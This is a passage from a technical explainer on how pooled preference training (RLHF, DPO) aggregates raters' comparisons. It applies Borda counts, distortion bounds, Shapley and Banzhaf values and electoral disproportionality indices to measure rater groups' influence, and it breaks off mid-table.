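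### Borda counts and the choice of alternatives

Most prompts have more than two plausible answers, so the result also depends on how training combines the pairwise comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. They assumed that raters see all pairs equally often and that the reward model can assign any reward to any answer.

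The name comes from a voting rule. With three options, each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, shown here with the options relabelled X, Y and Z.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

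Z wins the Borda count with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Two other well-known rules produce different winners. Instant runoff eliminates Z because it has the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs rule uses majorities between pairs of options, which form a cycle here because X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. It discards the narrowest majority, X's over Y, so Y wins.

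If the voters were raters and the options were answers, pooled training would give Z the highest reward. With a small β, the model would then usually answer Z, even though only six of the 23 raters like it best.

Borda counts also reward strategic voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, suppose two of the nine people who like Y best pretend to prefer X to Z. Z loses two points and X gains two, so Y wins with 24 points to Z's 23 and X's 22, even though Y's supporters haven't recruited anyone or made any extra comparisons.

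The developer's choice of which answers to compare can also change which group's favorite ranks first. Shirali and colleagues extend the Borda result to DPO and to datasets in which some answers appear more often than others. In one of their examples, half the population likes answer 1 best and the other half likes answer 2 best. Answer 2 wins very slightly more than half of the direct comparisons between them, but answer 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with a third answer, while answer 2 wins 52%. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, answer 2 has the higher Borda count, but at 4% answer 1 does. This result holds even with infinitely many comparisons.

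Making all the raters noisier can also change the winner. In the same example, with the three answers sampled equally, halving every difference in reward before people choose moves answer 2 ahead of answer 1. Each rater's favourite stays the same, and so does the answer with the highest average reward.

Pooled training sometimes favours an answer that nobody feels strongly about. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but narrowly rank first, winning 50.3% of their comparisons.

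The researchers found the same pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not too likely" came first by Borda count, although it was each group's second or third preference. "Not at all likely" came first by average reward. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. Because the researchers calculated these results from survey answers, they show that the two rules can pick different winners from real opinions, but not how often this happens in training.

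### When some people care much more than others

Since comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, pooled training can fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are government aid for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but could seriously harm those who need the money.

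Better recruitment might not help, because high-income students could be a majority of the target population too. More data might not help either. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited data, no method that has only anonymous comparisons can always rank answers by average utility, meaning how much people benefit from them on average. They also warn that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

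Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no average utility is lost, and 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

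The result depends on how sharply people choose. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(s × difference in utility). A large s means that people nearly always choose what is better for them, and a small s means that they often choose almost at random. Gölz and colleagues write β for this quantity, but it has nothing to do with the penalty. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

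D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. RLHF without a penalty has a distortion of at most D², and for large s its worst case is at least about s, or twice D.

| Sharpness s | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty (D²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More decisive raters make the problem worse because their choices contain less information about how strongly they feel. For example, suppose s = 5 and one answer has a utility of 1 for 10% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for that 10% and 0.044 for the rest. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, while the majority only slightly prefers the others, so every pair of answers splits 50-50. The special answer has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but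 the comparisons don't distinguish it from the rest.

Limiting how far the model can move from its starting point can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with s. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly see comparisons with one very common answer, and the reward model fits these at the expense of a rarely compared pair of other answers. But the starting model almost never gives the common answer, so the trained model has to choose between the other two, and it picks the wrong one. The example relies on a large difference between the answers raters see and those the starting model gives. It is an open question whether RLHF's distortion can still grow this fast when the two match.

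An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a limit on how far the model can move. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It still isn't proportional, because with only two answers and no limit, it always gives the one that wins more comparisons, even if the margin is 51 to 49.

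The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure distortion separately for each group by comparing what its members get with the best fixed mix of answers for that group. Their method gives different groups different answers. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. But the system has to know which groups a user belongs to when it answers, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training a language model.

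Distortion measures how well the outcome serves people, not how much influence they have over it. A group with very little influence may be satisfied because others happen to share its preferences, and a group with a proportional share can still lose heavily on the few questions that matter most to it.

### The case for pooled training

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason why RLHF works as well as it does despite these results. It argues that the usual way of collecting data, in which exactly one rater judges each pair of answers, avoids one of the main problems. Borda counts can miss the Condorcet winner, an answer that wins a majority against each of the others. With one rater per pair, however, pooled training always gives the Condorcet winner the highest reward, if there is one.

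This works because each pair is judged only once, so one answer clearly wins and the other loses. An answer's Borda count then depends only on how many others it beats, and an answer that beats all the others gets the highest possible count. Assuming one judgment per pair is fairly realistic, since paying a second rater to judge each pair would double the cost of the data.

However, the theorem concerns the majority among the recorded judgments, and with one rater per pair that majority is a single person. Suppose B's favourite of three answers is the one that everyone in A and C likes least. Suppose also that a different rater judges each pair, and that raters are drawn in proportion to the groups' shares of the data. The chance that B's raters judge both pairs containing its favourite is then 0.5625², or 32%. When they do, the answer that 70% of the population likes least is the Condorcet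 winner of the recorded judgments, and training correctly identifies it as such. If the data matched the population, the chance would be 9%.

If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, the Condorcet winner is that person's first choice. But to generalise to other prompts, the reward model must combine different raters' judgments of similar answers, so the one-rater assumption no longer holds for the combined data.

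The theorem also assumes that the reward model can assign any reward to any answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that when rewards must be a linear function of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry training may rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. Real reward models fall between these two cases, because neural networks are more flexible than linear functions but still cannot set the reward for each answer independently.

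Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this success is largely a side effect of saving money. For datasets with several raters per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the results. This guarantees that the Condorcet winner ranks first, but it further reduces minorities' influence. In the two-answer example, B wins 56.25% of the comparisons, and the majority vote would raise that to 100% before β had any effect.

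They also propose a stricter standard, group preference matching. It divides people into groups whose preferences a Bradley–Terry model can represent, then averages how often each group would want each answer, weighted by group size. In the two-answer example with reweighted data, this means giving answer 1 in 70% of cases and answer 2 in 30%. Pooled training achieves this split at β = 1 if the starting model gives both answers equal probability, but with three or more answers it can fail to meet the standard even when the data match the population perfectly.

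## Ways to measure a group's influence on a trained model

A group's influence share depends on what counts as influence. A developer could count what the group put into training, or estimate how much the model would change if the group changed its mind. The developer could also compare the model with one trained without the group, average the group's effect over different combinations of groups, or check how well the finished model serves the group. Some of these measures don't produce shares. In the three-group example, the others put B's share anywhere from about 17% to 100%, depending partly on how the developer weights the data.

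| Measure | Definition for a group | What a developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input share | Its fraction of the raters, the comparisons or the weight in the training loss | Records of who made each comparison |
| Sensitivity | Change in the model's behaviour per unit of change in the group's preferences | A formula, or one retraining per group with altered judgments |
| Presence effect | Difference between the model and one trained without the group | One retraining per group, or an estimate from influence functions |
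| Shapley or Banzhaf value | Average effect of adding the group to combinations of other groups | Results for every combination, or 2ⁿ of them for n groups |
| Agreement or welfare | How often, or how much, the model gives the group what it wants | A separate record of the group's preferences |

Researchers have already applied presence effects, Shapley values and welfare measures to preference data. Using them to measure each rater group's share of influence is an adaptation of that work, as are the calculations for the three-group example below.

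Most of these calculations use the earlier two-answer question, on which B prefers answer 2 and A and C prefer answer 1. Unless stated otherwise, β is 1 and the starting model is neutral, so the trained model's answers match the comparisons.

### Input share

The simplest measure is a group's share of what goes into training:

q = total weight of the group's comparisons / total weight of all comparisons

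Calculating it requires no training runs. If every comparison has the same weight, the shares in the example are 37.5, 56.25 and 6.25%.

However, weights are often unequal. Suppose each rater in A and C ranks five answers to one prompt, which yields 10 comparisons, and each rater in B ranks four answers to each of five prompts, which yields 30. If the loss averages the comparisons within each ranking, as InstructGPT's did, each ranking counts equally. B supplies 150 of the 220 rankings, so its share rises to 68.2%, while A's falls to 27.3% and C's to 4.5%. The share of the loss is the better measure because it reflects what training uses.

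A group's input share stays the same whether its raters choose carefully or click at random, and whether or not their preferences differ from everyone else's.

### Sensitivity

Let f be the fraction of a group's comparisons that favour a given answer. The fraction of all comparisons that favour it, F, is the average over groups weighted by their input shares:

F = q_A f_A + q_B f_B + q_C f_C

If f_B rises by a small amount, F rises by q_B times that amount. A group's sensitivity on a single question therefore equals its input share, and the sensitivities add up to 1. If a tenth of B's comparisons switched from answer 2 to answer 1, the trained model's rate of giving answer 2 would fall by 5.6 percentage points. The same switch in C would move that rate by only 0.6 points in the other direction.

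This is the best argument for using a group's share of comparisons as its influence share. The share of comparisons is the rate at which the group can move the result, provided that q counts only comparisons on the question at hand.

When β is not 1, the power law for the model's answers multiplies every group's sensitivity by the same factor, so the sensitivities keep their relative sizes. At β = 0.1, this factor is 2.8 for the data as collected but only 0.01 if the data match the population. In the second case, B still has 30% of the total sensitivity, but the total is close to zero because answer 1 is so far ahead that a small change in any group's preferences has almost no effect.

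Sensitivity measures how much a group could change the model, so it is the same for raters who click at random as for raters who choose consistently. The pull calculated earlier, a group's share multiplied by (2c − 1), measures how strongly the group is influencing the model now.

For a real model, a developer can change some of a group's judgments, retrain, and measure how the model's behavior changes. This takes at least one extra training run per group, and usually several, because even two runs on identical data differ slightly. The result depends on which judgments the developer changes. A model might be very sensitive to a group's judgments on questions about cooking and much less sensitive to its judgments on questions about religion.

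### Presence effect

Compared with training without a group, including its comparisons changes F by

q(f − F) / (1 − q)

For a small change in the group's weight, the effect is proportional to the numerator, q(f − F). This first-order presence effect depends on both how much data the group supplies and how much the group differs from the pool. The table shows both versions for answer 2.

| Group | Sensitivity | First-order presence effect | Full presence effect (with the group minus without it) |
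|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | −0.211 | −0.338 |
| B | 0.5625 | +0.246 | +0.5625 |
| C | 0.0625 | −0.035 | −0.038 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0.1875 |

First-order effects always add up to zero, because q × f and q × F both sum to F over all groups, so they cancel. The effects therefore can't be converted to shares by dividing by their total, and the negative values also rule out indices that need non-negative shares.

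Ignoring the minus signs does not help, because the positive and negative effects are equal in total size. A group that is the only one on its side of a question therefore always gets exactly half of the sum. For example, B would have 50% of the influence whether it made nine comparisons or 900.

The same cancellation occurs when training covers many questions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calculates how giving slightly more weight to one rater's judgments on one question would change people's average welfare. It proves that, if utility is a linear function of an answer's features, these effects average zero across the training data after pooled training. Average welfare would still rise if some judgments had more weight and others less. If the weights were the best possible for average welfare,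 each effect would be zero.

Retraining without a group is the most direct way to measure its presence effect, but it is expensive for a large model. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of each comparison from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. For a comparison d, the estimate is

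influence of d = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the loss on the comparison, and L is the loss on a separate validation set that the developer chose. ∇ is the gradient, which measures how a loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how quickly the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive result means that giving the comparison more weight would worsen the model's predictions on the validation set.

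For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the gradient ∇ℓ(d) is proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, so comparisons it already predicts well have little influence. But switching the rater's choice would change the gradient by the same amount whether or not the model predicted the original choice. A group whose choices the model predicts well can therefore have a very small presence effect but as much sensitivity as its share of the data implies.

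The Hessian requires the most computation and memory. Min and colleagues adjusted only 42 million parameters when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, but the full matrix would still have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They replaced it with an approximation that needs only the gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. This reduced the storage for their 15,000 training comparisons from about 2.4 terabytes to less than 4 gigabytes. The calculation was 2.5 times as fast as with earlier methods.

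To test the estimates, the researchers altered Anthropic's public dataset so that 6.56% of the choices wrongly favoured the longer answer. In a separate test, 4.17% wrongly favoured the more flattering one. The influence estimates identified the altered comparisons better than GPT-4o and several standard methods for detecting outliers. The researchers also applied their method to the original data, and human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

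A developer could add up these estimates for all of a group's comparisons, but the total depends on the validation set. Min and colleagues used a set of concise answers to find raters' bias towards length and a different set to find flattery. If the validation set consisted of A's judgments, A's training comparisons would probably look helpful and B's harmful. Using a separate validation set for each group would avoid this, and would show whether each group's data improve or worsen the model's predictions for each of the others. Influence functions also assume that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum, which is generally untrue for neural networks, so a developer should check a few totals by retraining.

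### Shapley and Banzhaf values

A presence effect can be misleading when several groups want the same thing. If A, B and C all preferred answer 1, removing any one of them would change nothing, so every presence effect would be zero even though the raters determined the result.

The Shapley value, from game theory, handles this by considering smaller pools as well. Imagine that the groups join the pool one at a time in random order. A group's Shapley value is the average change it causes when it joins:

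φ(g) = sum over all sets S without g of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with g) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of groups, v(S) is the result of training on the groups in S, and |S| is the number of groups in S. The groups' values always add up to the difference in result between training on everyone and training on no one.

The best-known application of the Shapley value is to voting, where v(S) is 1 if the groups in S have a majority and 0 if they don't. Pooled training approaches this case as β falls towards zero, because the model then always gives the answer that wins more comparisons. With the data as collected, B has 56.25% of the comparisons and wins whatever the others do, so its Shapley value is 1 and those of A and C are 0.

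If groups A, B and C have population weights of 50, 30 and 20%, no group has a majority alone. A has a majority with either B or C, but B and C together only tie with A. Of the six orders in which the groups can join a coalition, A completes the majority in the four where it joins second or last. In the other two, A joins first and the next group completes the majority.

| Group | Population weight | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
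|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4/6 | 3/4 |
| B | 30% | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 20% | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The last column gives the Banzhaf value, which is the fraction of the possible combinations of other groups in which adding the group changes the outcome, regardless of order. These values don't have to add up to 1, but rescaling them so that they do gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Treating a tie as half a win doesn't change any of the values in the table.

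By either measure, B has no more power than C despite having one and a half times the weight. Small changes in weight can also cause large changes in power. If A's weight were 50.1%, it would have all the power, but at 49.9%, B and C together could outvote it, and each group would have a third of the power. A developer who estimated population shares from a survey could not reliably tell these cases apart.

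Shapley values can also divide up a change in how often the model gives an answer, instead of a win or loss. With β = 1, v(S) can be how often the trained model gives answer 2, which is 50% before training. The values are then −0.346 for A, +0.604 for B and −0.196 for C. They add up to 0.0625, the increase from 50% to 56.25%. C's value is more than half the size of A's, although A supplies six times as much data. When C joins first, its 100 comparisons alone decide the result. The formula averages over all orders and counts this case as heavily as the others, although in practice nobody would train a model on those comparisons alone.

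The number of combinations doubles with every added group, so three groups have eight, including the empty one, while nine have 512. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a shortcut for nine sources of preference data. It trains one model per source and uses these nine models to reconstruct the results for every combination, with errors about as large as the normal variation between training runs. The method then scores the selected answers with three different reward models. The sources' Shapley values were broadly consistent across the three, but they measured each source's contribution to reward-model scores. A group could therefore have a low value because it moved the model towards answers that those reward models score poorly.

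### Do power indices describe real influence?

A long-running problem with power indices in political science is that real voters don't behave as the indices assume. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) points out that the Banzhaf value, for example, is the probability that a vote is decisive if everyone votes independently by tossing a fair coin.

The assumption matters most in two-stage systems, such as the US Electoral College, in which each state usually awards all its electoral votes to one candidate. If people voted by tossing coins, results in large states would be extremely close in percentage terms, because random votes largely cancel out. In a state with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the state would be proportional to 1/√n. If the state's electoral votes were proportional to n, each of its voters would have power proportional to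 √n, so residents of large states would have an unfair advantage. Many specialists therefore recommended weights proportional to the square root of the population. Under this rule, a nation of 400 million people should have only ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million.

Gelman and colleagues tested whether larger electorates have closer results. The coin-tossing model implies that the percentage margin shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit across states was n^(−0.16). Margins in elections for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national offices also depended only weakly on electorate size. When they removed nationwide swings from the presidential data and assigned congressional districts to states at random, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the model predicts.

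The rule fails because people in the same region or country tend to shift together. Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair and that square-root weights give people in large jurisdictions too little influence.

Defenders reply that the indices describe the rules of a voting system, regardless of people's preferences at the time. Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues for counting every combination of votes equally because each voter has the right to choose freely. On this view, a constitution should not give people less power because their neighbours usually agree with them. Gelman and colleagues accept that weights should not depend on temporary political patterns, but point out that treating voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Their alternative also treats every voter alike, but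 allows for neighbours voting similarly.

For rater groups, the criticism is convincing when describing an existing model. In the example with population weights, both indices give B and C equal power. But A and C always agree on this question, so B can never change the winner, which an index that ignores preferences cannot show. The reply is more convincing when a developer is choosing weights for future prompts and does not yet know which groups will agree.

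The square-root rule does not apply to ordinary pooled training, because the groups do not first take their own majority votes. It could apply if a developer trained a separate model for each group and combined the models' outputs by vote. Square-root weights would then give groups A, B and C 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3% of the votes. These weights would be reasonable only if members of the same group chose almost independently of one another, in which case there would be little reason to group them.

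### Influence and luck

The simplest measure of how well a model serves a group is how often it gives the group's preferred answer. In the one-question example, this is 43.75% for A, 56.25% for B and 43.75% for C. The figures add up to more than 100% because A and C prefer the same answer. C therefore scores the same as A, with a sixth of the data.

The political philosopher Brian Barry divided success, or getting the outcome one wants, into luck and decisiveness. Luck is how often a person would have succeeded without doing anything, and decisiveness is the difference the person's efforts make. For a group of raters, luck can be how often the model gives the group's answer after training without the group's ratings.

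| Group | Success | Luck | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.75% | 10% | 33.75 points |
| B | 56.25% | 0% | 56.25 points |
| C | 43.75% | 40% | 3.75 points |

Nearly all of the model's agreement with group C is due to group A. If A's members changed their preferences, C would lose most of that agreement, and its own 100 comparisons could do little to prevent the loss. A developer who measured only agreement would miss this dependence.

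Decisiveness can be negative. Suppose a group supplies 20% of the comparisons and chooses answer 1 in 60% of them, while everyone else chooses it 90% of the time. The model gives answer 1 in 84% of cases with the group's data and 90% without it. Including the group's data makes its preferred answer less common because the group favors that answer less strongly than everyone else does. The group's sensitivity is still positive, at 20%, because stronger support from the group would make the answer more common.

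### The impact vector

Agreement counts trivial and serious questions equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare instead. They describe each option by a list of features. In their data on kidney allocation, these include the years a patient has waited and the years of life a transplant would add. Each person n has a list of weights, θₙ, that shows how much they value each feature. If two options differ in their features by α, the person's difference in utility is α · θₙ, the sum of each feature difference multiplied by its weight.

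A model with weights θ chooses the first option with probability σ(α · θ). Its impact is

ψ = average over questions of α × (σ(α · θ) − ½)

Each entry of ψ is how much more of a feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, which is negative if a coin toss would have suited them better.

Suppose half the questions offer a choice between a brief answer and a long one, and half between a formal answer and a casual one. The two answers in each pair differ by one unit. The model chooses brief answers 80% of the time and formal ones 40% of the time. Its impact is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on brevity and 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 on formality. A user who weights brevity at 2 and formality at 1 has a welfare of 0.25, and a user who weights them at −1 and 2 has a welfare of −0.25.

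This calculation of "impact" does not depend on who supplied the training data, so it does not measure influence. Two people with the same preferences have the same welfare even if one made every comparison and the other made none.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training has the same impact as choosing a rater at random for each question and doing what that rater would do. This requires that the questions in training match those in use and that the trained model chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, as it does here at β = 1. If all raters judge the same mix of questions, the model's impact is the average impact of models fitted to each rater, weighted by each rater's share of the data. A person's welfare is therefore a sum of contributions from all raters' judgments, including their own.

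To measure influence directly, the researchers define a participation externality as the change in one person's welfare when another person's data enter training. This is a presence effect measured in units of welfare. They calculated it for people in four datasets, including 2,387 raters from Community Alignment who each made at least 20 comparisons. For that dataset, a language model converted the answers into numbers, which the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features. They then fitted a preference model to each person. They did not train a chatbot, so the results describe the preferences and the mathematics of combining them, but not the complications of a full training process.

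When people chose almost deterministically, some Community Alignment raters had negative welfare under pooled training, and some did under the choice that maximised average welfare. Setting a minimum welfare for everyone could prevent this, but it lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with the rest.

They also calculated how much welfare people lose on average if the model follows a randomly chosen person instead of making the best choice for everyone. Pooled training approaches following a randomly chosen person when raters are perfectly consistent and supply equal amounts of data.

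| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Welfare loss | Reliability of externalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 15.7% | 0.90 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 26.0% | 0.39 |
| Food donations | 45 | 31.0% | 0.46 |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 69 | 41.8% | 0.08 |

The loss was greatest where majorities were narrowest. The last column shows the correlation between externalities calculated from two random halves of each person's comparisons. The estimates were stable with about 480 comparisons per person, poor with 45 to 69, and close to noise for Moral Machine. Most raters make too few comparisons for a reliable measure of one person's influence on another. Averages over large groups should be steadier, because individual errors partly cancel out.

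### Models trained on one group at a time

A more direct approach is to train separate models on different groups' judgments and compare them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the answers came from a model without safety training, so many were likely to be offensive.

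The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from both groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

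| Comparison | Quality | Difference, averaged over seven models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

The differences, about 3 to 5 percentage points, match differences in how the groups rated the original answers. Men had found the same answers less toxic than women had, and conservative and Black participants had found them more emotionally aware. The results may arise because training changes the model less when raters see less wrong with its answers. Training on one quality had no significant effect on the other.

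Technical choices often mattered more than whose ratings were used. Training on all participants' toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority vote for each answer reduced it by only 0.158. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Participants also disagreed a lot within each group, so a label such as "liberal" covers a wide range of judgments.

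The experiment compares pools made up entirely of one group, which exaggerates the effect of a realistic imbalance. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, moving from an even split to 69% men, as in Community Alignment's Indian sample, would raise the toxicity score by 0.19 × 0.035, or about 0.007. This would be very hard to detect in a single model. But the prompts covered a narrow subject, and the groups might differ more on others.

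An earlier experiment shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. Lerner and colleagues trained small classifiers on different groups' judgments about whether a moderator should treat two comments alike. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the data and tested every classifier on every group, where a score of 50% is no better than chance.

| Judgments to predict | Classifier trained on the same group | Classifier trained on the other group |
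|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White raters' | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White raters' | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under-38s' | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| Raters' aged 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

In four of the six rows, the classifier trained on the other group did better, although some of these differences are within the margin of error. For example, a classifier trained only on White raters' judgments predicted non-White raters' judgments more accurately than one trained only on non-White raters' judgments. The amount of data and the level of disagreement differed between groups, which may explain part of this. The judgments were also raters' guesses about what the average American would think, because the larger dataset had few personal opinions. On a common test set, the classifiers' accuracy still differed significantly by the gender, race and age of the people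 who supplied the training data.

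## Disproportionality indices applied to rater groups

Taagepera and Grofman (2003) compared 19 indices of disproportionality or of vote swings between elections in *Mapping the Indices of Seats–Votes Disproportionality and Inter-Election Volatility*. The main disproportionality indices differ in how they define unfairness.

The calculations below use a group's share of the comparisons as its influence share, q, because this equals its sensitivity on a single question. Any other measure would work if its shares are non-negative and add up to 1. All the applications to raters adapt the electoral measures.

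| Group | Population share (p) | Influence share (q) | Gap (q − p) | Advantage ratio (q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 37.5% | −12.5 points | 0.75 |
| B | 30% | 56.25% | +26.25 points | 1.875 |
| C | 20% | 6.25% | −13.75 points | 0.3125 |

### Indices based on gaps

The Loosemore–Hanby index, which dates from 1971, is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

½ × Σ |q − p|

In the example, the index is (12.5 + 26.25 + 13.75) / 2 = 26.25 percentage points. The sum counts each misallocated point twice, once in the group that lacks it and once in the group that has it in excess. Halving the sum therefore gives the fraction of influence that would have to move between groups to make every share proportional. Of the 1,600 comparisons, B has 420 too many, A has 200 too few and C has 220 too few. The index gives a misallocated point the same weight whether it comes from a large group or a small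 one.

The Loosemore–Hanby index also doesn't reflect how the gaps between vote share and seat share are spread across parties. Gallagher shows this with two elections. In the first, two parties win 60% and 40% of the votes and 64% and 36% of the seats. In the second, four parties with 15% of the votes each win 16% of the seats each, and four with 10% each win 9% each. The index is 4 points in both elections, although no party in the second is more than one point from its proportional share.

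Gallagher's own index, also called the least squares index, squares the gaps so that large ones count for more:

√(½ × Σ (q − p)²)

The Gallagher index is 4 points for the two-party election and 2 for the eight-party one. In the three-group example, it is √((12.5² + 26.25² + 13.75²) / 2), or about 22.7 points. Because the index squares each gap, one badly misrepresented group of raters raises it more than several slightly misrepresented groups with the same total gap. With only two groups, the two indices are equal. Men made up 69% of the raters in Community Alignment's Indian sample, against a target of 50%, so both indices are 19 points for gender.

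The figure of 22.7 is harder to explain than the Loosemore–Hanby figure because it does not correspond to any amount of influence that would have to move. Trinity College Dublin's *Least squares index* reports that in 2016 Canada's minister of democratic institutions held up the formula in the House of Commons while complaining about a committee's report on electoral reform. The index is nevertheless a standard measure in political science, and the same page links to its values for over 1,450 elections.

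Rae's index divides the sum of the absolute gaps by the number of groups instead of by 2. The result is the average gap per group, which is 17.5 points in the example. Including many small groups can make the index misleadingly low.

### Indices based on ratios

A gap of about five points is a larger relative advantage for a small group than for a large one. Gallagher contrasts a party that wins 55% of the seats with 50.1% of the votes and a party that wins 5% of the seats with 0.1% of the votes. Both gaps are 4.9 points, but the advantage ratio (seat share divided by vote share) is 1.1 for the first party and 50 for the second.

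The Sainte-Laguë index takes this into account by dividing each squared gap by the group's population share. Hanretty gives a second form of the same formula, in terms of advantage ratios:

Σ (q − p)² / p = Σ p × (q/p − 1)²

The index is about 0.355 in the example. B contributes almost two-thirds of this, C 27% and A 9%. C contributes more than A, although their gaps are nearly the same size, because C is a much smaller group.

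The second form can be read as the variance of the advantage ratio across the target population. A randomly chosen member of that population belongs to a group whose ratio is 0.75 with a probability of 50%, 1.875 with a probability of 30%, and 0.3125 with a probability of 20%. The index equals the variance because the average ratio is always 1. Its square root, 0.60, is the standard deviation.

The d'Hondt index is the largest advantage ratio:

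max (q/p)

This index is 1.875 in the example and measures only how over-represented the most over-represented group is. If C had no raters and A made C's comparisons as well as its own, the index would still be 1.875. It is useful for detecting whether one group dominates the data, but not whether another is missing.

The max–min ratio, which divides the largest ratio by the smallest, does depend on the worst-off group. Here it is 1.875 / 0.3125 = 6, so B has six times as much influence as C relative to population.

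The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in training measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, can also compare two sets of shares:

Σ p × ln(p/q)

The index is about 0.188 in the example. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives e^(−0.188) = 0.83, which is the geometric mean of the advantage ratios, weighted by population. This mean is 1 if every group has proportional influence and less than 1 otherwise. The logarithm also turns a product of recruitment and activity factors into a sum, which helps trace disproportion to its causes.

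The divergence is especially sensitive to groups with very little influence. Suppose that half of C's remaining share went to B, leaving C with 3.125%. The Loosemore–Hanby index would rise by 12%, the Sainte-Laguë index by 30% and the divergence by 65%. If C had no influence, the divergence would be infinite.

Gallagher dismisses another index, based on the equal-proportions method of allocating seats, as useless for elections because it becomes infinite when a party wins no seats, as small parties often do. An infinite value is easier to defend for raters, because a developer can give more weight to a small group's comparisons but can't use weighting to include a group that made no comparisons.

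The divergence depends on the order of p and q. Swapping them gives 0.173 and changes the case in which the divergence is infinite. It is then infinite when people outside the target population supply some of the data. The Sainte-Laguë and d'Hondt indices are also infinite in that case.

### Comparing stages and identifying who gains

The next table gives the indices for three sets of influence shares from the example. The first set is each group's share of raters (60, 30 and 10% for A, B and C), the second is its share of all comparisons, and the third is its share of the 400 comparisons on contested topics (22.5, 75 and 2.5%).

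| Measure | Raters | All comparisons | Contested comparisons |
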